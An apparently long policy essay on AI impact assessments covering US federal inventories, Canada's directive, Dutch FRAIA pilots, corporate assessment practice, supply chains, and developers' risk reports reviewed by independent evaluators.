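Agencies decided that 110 AI uses in the 2025 inventories were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with the Biden administration's equivalent labels, agencies kept 175 as high-impact and removed 32 from the category. They added eight other uses to it. For more than half of the 32 removed, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for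 a decision.

Some downgrades may simply reflect new rules. According to Brookings, the earlier test covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. That test is easier to meet than the new one, so an agency could apply both honestly and get different answers.

A downgrade can also correct an exaggerated label. The Energy Department's Copilot assistants are general office software, and fully assessing a tool that drafts emails would waste time that could go to assessing a fraud-scoring system. But the label applies to each use rather than to the product as a whole, so if a team at Oak Ridge began ranking job applicants with Copilot, that use would need its own classification.

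Other cases are harder to judge. The table below includes one upgrade for comparison.

| System | Change | Published reason | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services: software that reads reports about the safety of children released from its care | No longer in the heavier category | It only extracts data and checks that forms are complete | Whether it still recommends which reports staff should read first |
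| Customs and Border Protection: mobile identity tool for travellers | Downgraded | None, and the agency erased its entries on safeguards | The erased entries, and any change in the tool since January |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services: search of visa applicants' data, with facial recognition | Downgraded | It is an advanced search function, not a principal basis for a decision | What officers do after a match, and what else they check |
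| ICE: licence plate reader | Moved from operation back to a pilot | None, and the agency erased its entries on safeguards | Whether ICE now uses it in fewer places, with an end date |
| Transportation Security Administration: "Answer Engine" screening tool | Upgraded to high-impact | None, but the agency described its safeguards | Why travellers have no appeal |

The surest sign that a downgrade is a correction is a change in what the software does or a new fact about how staff use it. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services listed a tool that would recommend a priority order for reports about children. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry that does not mention priorities, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The downgrade makes sense if the department removed that function, but if it only shortened the description, the software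 could still delay an urgent report by ranking it low.

A convincing reason for ruling out a tool explains how its output is used. FedScoop reports that Homeland Security ruled out ELITE, a Palantir tool that produces leads, because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data". But officers may use an address to choose which door to knock on. A reader would need to know what officers do with the addresses and how often they act on one without other evidence.

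A downgrade in the week of a deadline is weaker grounds for suspicion, because a deadline is also when busy people get around to reading their own inventory. Erasing the old entries is worse. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that "the file gets thinner" just when the agency has most to explain. An agency could easily avoid this by keeping the old entry next to the new one, with the date and the name of whoever approved the change.

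In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including helping to evaluate applicants, are not high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that software could summarise and recommend candidates without any of the minimum safeguards.

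An agency can test whether a review is independent. Suppose software recommends 40 of 200 applicants, and managers, who make every decision, interview 38 of those 40 but only four of the other 160. An applicant's chance of an interview is then 95% with a recommendation and 2.5% without one. The managers may be following the software, or both may be identifying good candidates. As with the fraud investigators, the agency could check by giving the same files to other reviewers without the software's output. If they chose much the same people, OPM's description would be fair.

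Independent review also takes time. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was giving his own view, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of human involvement at the same event. But if Rojas is right about staffing, some agencies will have trouble providing the review that OPM's exemption depends on.

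An independent review can expose a doubtful classification. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, reported no high-impact uses in the spring. It was testing a model to flag fraud in pandemic loans but had left the pilot out of its inventory. Managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), which links the pilot to a $300,000 contract with Palantir. The SBA accepted all six recommendations from the inspector general, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

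### Canada's publication record

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019, but few assessments appeared in its first years. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by three officials, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, counted five on the government's open data site. The officials gave three possible reasons: the directive covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had taken staff away, and many departments might not have known about the rules. They expected the number to rise.

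The number of published assessments may not have risen much. The later Western University count, cited in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found only about 12, but the earlier count used a different method, so the two do not establish a trend. To measure compliance, one would need to compare the systems that went into production under the directive each year with the assessments that departments published for them. The federal register would be a good starting point if each entry showed whether the directive applied.

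Bitar and colleagues also found gaps in the rules. The directive covered services to the public but not internal ones, so a department could use AI to screen its own job applicants without an assessment. It required tests for bias in data but not in models. Departments did not have to publish peer reviews or complete them before launch, and it was unclear when they had to release the questionnaire. The questionnaire also lacked adequate questions about why a department wanted to automate a decision.

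The officials proposed a change for each gap, and departments now publish a report or summary of the peer review before launch. The officials also wanted to review the directive every two years instead of every six months, because the short cycle caused practical problems. Frequent reviews leave a team less time to help departments follow the rules.

For the fourth review, officials studied research and foreign law and consulted the public until 8 January 2025. They planned to publish the results that spring, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The proposals included named approvers for lower-risk systems and peer review of the questionnaire answers. The Secretariat also issued guides to the directive's scope, to peer review and to the questionnaire, which it revised in 2025. These measures should improve the assessments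 that departments carry out, but they will do less about departments that never start one.

### Fifteen Dutch pilots

The Dutch government tried sending people to help public bodies with their assessments. In 2021, Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a set of questions for a group to discuss, for the Interior Ministry. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots in 2023 in which the university and Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technologists, guided public bodies through it. Eight of the pilots took place in municipalities, and the rest were in other bodies, including the tax authority, the military police and two provinces.

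The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for preparation and evaluation. Between three and 20 people attended a session, bringing legal, ethical and technical knowledge, and sometimes an outside developer joined them. Organisations were unsure which of the suggested participants they needed, and some questioned the value of a citizens' panel.

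Participants liked hearing why colleagues in other roles had made particular choices, and sceptics were pleasantly surprised. In some pilots, the group found no threat to fundamental rights but did find other ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible. A group that answered only the questions on the form might have missed these problems.

The same participants found the process slow. They could not always tell what a question meant or when an answer was good enough, and some struggled to decide whether their technology counted as an algorithm. Large groups lost time arguing about words, while small ones lacked people to ask critical questions. Five hours was enough to make people aware of the risks, but often too short to examine data quality or performance. The technologists wanted to go deeper during the sessions, but the university thought each organisation should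 do so afterwards.

Straatman and colleagues recommend groups of four to eight people, an independent moderator, and a quick scan to decide which algorithms need the full process. They also suggest a national pool of moderators, because a small municipality will rarely have enough high-risk algorithms to justify training its own. Municipalities that use the same algorithm could reuse parts of each other's assessments.

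The favourable comments deserve some caution. Every organisation had volunteered and chosen its own algorithm, so very controversial algorithms were less likely to be included. Utrecht University was evaluating a tool it had created, though it reported plenty of criticism. The university generally did not see the completed documents, so the pilots provide good evidence about running a discussion but little about whether anyone changed an algorithm afterwards.

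Rights assessments were still far from routine in the Netherlands two years later. In February 2026, the national register listed more than 1,300 algorithms but at most 196 assessments, other than DPIAs, that could have been a FRAIA or similar. Many of those algorithms may not need such an assessment.

### Recurring problems and the remedies tried

An agency cannot assess a system it does not know about. The US Department of Agriculture asked staff once a year to report their own uses of AI, and its inspector general could not verify that the resulting list of 82 uses was complete. According to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), 73 of the 82 had gone into operation without the security authorisation the department requires. The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked high-impact and asked for the department's reviews of them, which it had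 not carried out or documented as required.

The department agreed to add an AI checklist to every IT purchase by 30 June 2026. Staff must confirm that the use is in the inventory and that someone has determined its impact, and the chief AI officer can refuse the purchase. This should catch new products better than a yearly email, but it would miss a free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser. The department also promised to use OMB's impact assessment template for all its AI uses by 30 September.

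The checklist could also help with late starts. Nearly all the Dutch pilots examined an algorithm that the organisation had already built or was already using, so the team had made many of the choices under discussion months earlier. When the technology news site MeriTalk reported on the FBI's nine high-impact uses before the April deadline, none had a completed impact assessment. Extra time, a common remedy, did not prevent later delays at Homeland Security. OMB gave the department short extensions for five uses under the Biden administration's rules, FedScoop reported, but the department was months late again in 2026.

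*Staff turnover* can cause an agency to lose track of its duties. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirement had been developing since 2020. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that SBA officials could not explain why earlier inventories had never appeared, because the people responsible had left and nobody had kept records. FedScoop adds that the post of chief information officer had also changed hands several times. GAO recommended written procedures with defined roles, and the SBA agreed in May. In September its inspector general found that the agency still had not convened its AI governance board.

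Public bodies are short of people with AI skills. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the federal government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The Biden administration launched a drive to hire about 250 people by summer 2024 and 500 more over the following year. When the government cut jobs in early 2025, many recent recruits were still on probation and easy to dismiss, though it is unclear how many left. The current administration is recruiting technologists for two-year terms. This brings in expertise quickly, but someone who helps assess a system before launch may have left by its second annual review.

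The discussions themselves take relatively little time. A five-hour FRAIA with four to eight people takes 20 to 40 hours of staff time. If Veterans Affairs held one for each of its 90 high-impact uses in operation, it would need 1,800 to 3,600 hours, or roughly one to two years of one person's work. Gathering the evidence would add to this and could easily take longer than the discussions. Several outside developers in the Dutch pilots also said they would have to charge their clients for the extra hours.

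Much of this work overlaps with the work other forms require. The vast majority of organisations in the Dutch pilots found completing both a FRAIA and a DPIA redundant, and Straatman and colleagues recommended merging them. The EU now lets deployers reuse parts of a DPIA in a FRIA, but how much time this saves will be clear only after the duty to complete a FRIA begins in December 2027.

Enforcement is weak in both Canada and the United States. Canada's compliance framework allows penalties ranging from extra training to fines for individuals, but the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive by the time of the third review. In the United States, the memorandum requires agencies to stop using AI that does not comply, but Homeland Security took until July to publish much of the missing information. Inspectors general have obtained more detailed answers and promises with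 target dates, but they can only recommend changes.

The Department of Agriculture's checklist is more promising because it lets an official reject a system before the department signs a contract. Refusing a purchase disappoints the people who wanted it, but switching off a system already in use may also mean finding staff to do its work by hand. An agency that has just cut those jobs will be reluctant to switch the system off.

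## Difficulties in companies

A company that builds an AI system usually knows more about it than any regulator, and has more to lose by writing down what is wrong with it. Suppose a health insurer buys an assistant that reads customers' medical bills and recommends whether to pay, query or refuse each claim. The software firm that sells the assistant runs it on a language model from a third company. A law could require all three companies to assess the assistant's effects, but their own staff would still decide what to look for and what to keep in the final report.

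### Selbst's argument

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst writes in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that private developers build almost all AI systems, including those that governments use. They work in secret, so the public cannot tell which design decisions lead to which harms. He argues that impact assessments suit this situation because the people best able to estimate a project's effects have too little reason to do so, and nobody else can.

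If only the company has the knowledge needed for an impact assessment, any law that requires one must leave the company a good deal of discretion and rely on its good faith. This weakens the law, because the company's lawyers want to avoid liability and its managers want a profitable product. The assessment gradually comes to serve those aims, even if nobody sets out to defeat the law.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in *Working Law* (2016), a book about American anti-discrimination law. The law's requirements were vague, so employers set up diversity offices, training courses and complaints procedures. Courts came to accept these as evidence of compliance, whether or not they made workplaces fairer. The insurer could likewise present an AI ethics committee that meets every month as evidence of compliance, even if the committee has never stopped anything.

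Selbst thinks assessments have two goals, better design and better public knowledge, and that companies can frustrate the first more easily. Developers are supposed to consider harms early, while the system is still easy to change. He expects this to work only in companies that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. The second goal requires less of companies, because lawmakers can learn from records of decisions and tests even if many companies do the minimum. If a few insurers honestly describe how their AI assistants misread bills, a regulator knows what to look for at other insurers.

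This is the main reason he still favors adopting assessments. Without such records, legislators who wrote strict rules would lack some of the information they need and would probably meet more resistance from industry. He also hopes that assessments will slowly make accountability a normal part of technical work. But he does not think regulation should stop there. Some systems, such as facial recognition, may need tougher rules immediately, and if reformers get only one chance to pass a law, it could be a mistake to use it for assessments.

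The public knowledge gained from impact assessments looks less reliable than Selbst suggests, because the companies that write candid ones are not a random sample. Suppose 100 insurers use such assistants and 30 write honest assessments, mostly those with good results to report. A regulator could learn from the 30 how assistants fail, but would underestimate how often. New York's employers had the same reason to publish only good audits. A regulator can correct for this if it has the power to inspect a few of the other 70.

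### What researchers found inside organisations

Better design also requires staff who know which harms to look for. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (FRA, 2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights held 38 interviews about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Twenty-six were with people whose organisations develop or use such systems, and 12 with outside experts. None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

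The gaps were often in the interviewees' own fields. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA also found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight to mitigate risks, with little evidence about when it works. The insurer would probably rely on it too, pointing out that an employee takes the final decision on every claim.

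The interviews suggest that a company starting now should not expect its staff to produce a good list of affected rights without help. They do not measure how well companies comply with the law, because they took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before anyone had a duty to carry out an FRIA, and the sample included public bodies.

Privacy assessments have been compulsory in the EU since 2018. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries.

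| Subject | What the professionals reported |
|---|---|
| Method | 14 used methods that they or their organisations had developed |
| Quality | 12 had no explicit test of whether an assessment was good enough |
| Affected people | 11 rarely or never involved them, and five did |
| Publication | Ten did not publish assessments externally, and five did |
| Rights | Five had carried out an FRIA |
| Obstacles | 23 described organisational or cultural problems, such as a focus on risks to the organisation |

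One consultant said that clients put a finished assessment aside and forget it. Another participant warned against opening with a broad question, such as whether a project uses personal data, because a team can answer "no" and avoid the full assessment. A team would find it harder to deny that its project uses names or fingerprints. But nearly all the participants also saw benefits. For example, an assessment can show senior managers what is happening in a distant part of a large organisation.

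Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals from them, and not every participant discussed every subject, so the figures are not rates for companies in general. The participants were experienced, though, and their trouble deciding what counts as good work suggests that more practice alone will not fix FRIAs.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how keeping records changes the work that people record. It is based on a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 had seen record-keeping change their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets, then changed it back after the audit.

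Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that they can record it. The insurer might divide an employee's work into opening a claim, reading the recommendation and choosing an outcome, then build software that logs each step. A phone call to the customer's doctor does not fit these categories, so the software does not record it, and busy employees may stop making such calls.

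A sensible reporting rule can bias employees towards accepting an AI assistant's advice. If they must write a reason only when they reject the advice, accepting it is quicker. The log will then show high agreement, which managers may take as proof that the assistant is accurate. An insurer, for example, could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all claims.

The survey relied on an online panel, and most respondents had no more than five years' experience. It covered record-keeping in general, and it counted a respondent who had seen one colleague evade record-keeping the same as one who saw this every day. The survey is good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how much damage they do.

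### When a written risk becomes evidence

Suppose the insurer's team writes, "The assistant wrongly recommends refusal more often when bills are in a foreign language." A customer who later sues may get hold of that sentence, because each side in an American civil case can usually demand the other's relevant documents. Confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice are generally protected, but the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the underlying facts are not.

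A company may ask its lawyers to commission the assessment and limit who can read it. This can protect frank legal advice, but it can also keep the findings from the engineers who need them. European companies must also consider regulators. FRA explains that Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation required by the Act when they need it for their work.

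Recording a risk creates the most legal danger when the company then does nothing about it. If the insurer records the language problem and launches anyway, the record is evidence that it knew. The same record may help its defence if it sends all such bills to a specialist. Fear of litigation therefore discourages companies from recording the harms that decision-makers most need to know about, which are those the company has not fixed and may have to accept.

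In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 16% of respondents said their organisation had to record information that it would rather not record. The legal worry could explain this, but so could dislike of the cost or the intrusion on privacy.

Leaving a risk out of the assessment does not protect the company, because emails and witnesses can still show what it knew. It is better for the team to record facts, uncertainties and actions, and leave legal conclusions to the lawyers. For example, the team can write "refused 10 of 60 valid claims" without adding "this is unlawful discrimination". Legislators could also let companies show assessments to a regulator without losing legal protection for them elsewhere. A broader immunity would encourage candour but could deprive injured people of the evidence they need.

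### Responsibility along the supply chain

Each of the three companies behind the assistant knows something that the others do not.

| Company | What it knows | What it can change | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model's general behaviour | The insurer's customers |
| Software firm | The assistant's instructions and permissions | What the assistant reads and displays | The model's training data |
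| Insurer | Its claims, complaints and staff workloads | How much staff rely on the advice | Why the model misreads a bill |

Companies that share an AI system can each describe their own part accurately and still miss a serious harm, because it arises from a combination of faults that look small to each of them. For example, a developer's model might sometimes confuse the day and month on a foreign bill, a software firm's screen might show the model's recommendation without the date, and an insurer might give its staff two minutes per claim. Together, these faults could lead the insurer to refuse claims because the treatment appears to predate the policy.

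One company therefore needs to trace the harm from the bill back to the refusal, and the insurer is best placed to do so because it decides the claims. The insurer can then assign each part of the solution to whoever controls it. But a deployer may not be able to make a large supplier change anything. A participant in the privacy study called this a "power imbalance".

Another participant, an adviser, described a partial remedy, an "umbrella" assessment of a cloud service on behalf of many organisations. The adviser had also used the bargaining power of institutions to obtain audit rights. Ten small insurers could likewise pay for one assessment of the software firm's product and negotiate together, although each would still have to examine its own claims process.

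Trade secrecy makes this harder. An American participant told Wairimu and colleagues that suppliers often make their privacy assessments vague on purpose, and supplier fact sheets have similar gaps. The software firm may not know much about the model either. The insurer doesn't need most of the secrets if it can test the assistant on its own insurance claims and is notified of changes. For the secrets that still matter, the three companies could give one reviewer confidential access to all the parts and let her tell the insurer which risks remain.

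### General-purpose models and agents

The insurer may soon use the same language model to answer customers' questions, screen job applicants and summarise complaints. The developer could not have assessed all these uses in advance, and it may replace the model within months. One large assessment will soon be out of date, so keeping three linked documents is more practical.

| Document | What it covers | When to revise it |
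|---|---|---|
| Use assessment | Who is affected, what staff do with the output, how people can object | When the purpose, the people affected, the permissions or the working practice changes |
| Model assessment | Languages, typical errors, security, the supplier's limits and data terms | When the insurer adopts another model or version |
| Update record | Test results before and after, and statements in the other documents that are no longer true | At every significant update |

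Suppose the insurer has 12 uses and gets three new versions in a year. A full assessment takes 15 working days, so repeating all 12 for each version would take 540 days. If the insurer instead spent ten days on each version and two days checking each use with that version, the total would be 102 days. Two days per use is enough only if the insurer has kept its test cases and the results raise no new concern.

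The update test should compare particular groups of cases as well as totals. Suppose the insurer keeps 900 valid past claims, 60 of them with foreign-language bills.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among 840 other claims | 19 | 8 |
| Wrong refusals among 60 foreign-language claims | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

The new version makes fewer mistakes overall but treats one group of customers much worse. The insurer could delay the update, or adopt it and have staff read all foreign-language bills themselves. The insurer should arrange in advance to keep the old version long enough to decide.

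Agents need further attention because they carry out tasks as well as give advice. If the software firm lets the assistant email customers and close claims, its use has changed even if the model is the same. The use assessment should list what the agent can read, send, spend, change and delete, and which of those actions need a person's approval. Errors also accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 30-step task without a mistake only about 74% of the time, if the errors were independent and it did not correct them.

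Open-ended uses are the hardest to assess. If every employee can give an AI agent any task, a company cannot describe all the tasks beforehand. It can set boundaries, such as no access to medical records and no decisions about individuals, then read a sample of the logs to see how employees use the agent. When a new use keeps appearing, it needs its own assessment.

### ISO/IEC 42005 and Microsoft's template

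A company that does not want to invent its own method can begin with the international standard ISO/IEC 42005. One part covers when to assess a system, who is responsible, which uses are sensitive or restricted, who approves the result and when to review it. Another covers what to document, including the system's data, model and setting, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. The standard also contains an example template.

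Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* in 2022. A product team describes the system, then examines each intended use separately, including the people affected, the benefits and harms, and the role of humans. The team also covers limitations, failures, misuse and sensitive uses, and lists mitigations for the harms. Examining each use separately suits general-purpose models well. The insurer could describe its system once, then complete the section on intended uses for both its claims assistant and its complaints tool.

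Neither ISO/IEC 42005 nor Microsoft's template guarantees a safe system or even an honest assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so a company can follow it closely and still accept an unreasonable risk. Companies can be certified against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI, but the certificate covers the company's management system and does not establish that a particular product treats people fairly. Microsoft's template is blank, so the public can see what questions its teams should consider, but not what they answered or whether anyone cancelled a product as a result.

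### Developers' risk reports and their evaluators

Some AI developers now publish long assessments of their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its second Risk Report in August 2026. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. It deals with severe dangers such as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that automates AI research. The insurer could use the report as background for a model assessment, but would still need to find out how the model reads medical bills.

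In the report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing much that it did not have to, on the assumption that it had not silently left out the worst. Readers cannot check that assumption themselves, so someone with access needs to do it.

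METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had such access. It reviewed Anthropic's February report and objected, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that the company's argument missed the important possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR (2026) published one review of the original text and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outsiders can compare the two to see how an assessment changes under review, which they can rarely do.

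Anthropic addressed the subject again in August. It reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low". According to rud.is, it was less sure of that rating than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Outside scrutiny of a company's judgement matters more when the company can learn little more from its own tests.

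Anthropic set out its terms for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six METR staff have access similar to employees' | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic cannot veto reports |
| Anthropic with other evaluators | Less than METR's | Depends on the arrangement | More limited rights |
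| OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed with each | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

An evaluator who can look around inside a company, as METR could at Anthropic, may find a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope. OpenAI used four evaluators, who may notice different things. But both companies chose their evaluators, whereas the auditors in the Gujarat experiment did not depend on the factories for their appointment or fees. A right to remove confidential information can also let a company withhold a great deal, because almost everything inside an AI company is confidential.

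METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows a simple way to limit the damage from redactions. It includes a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The insurer's reviewer could sign a similar statement without revealing trade secrets, and could refuse to sign if the insurer had removed the results for foreign-language bills.
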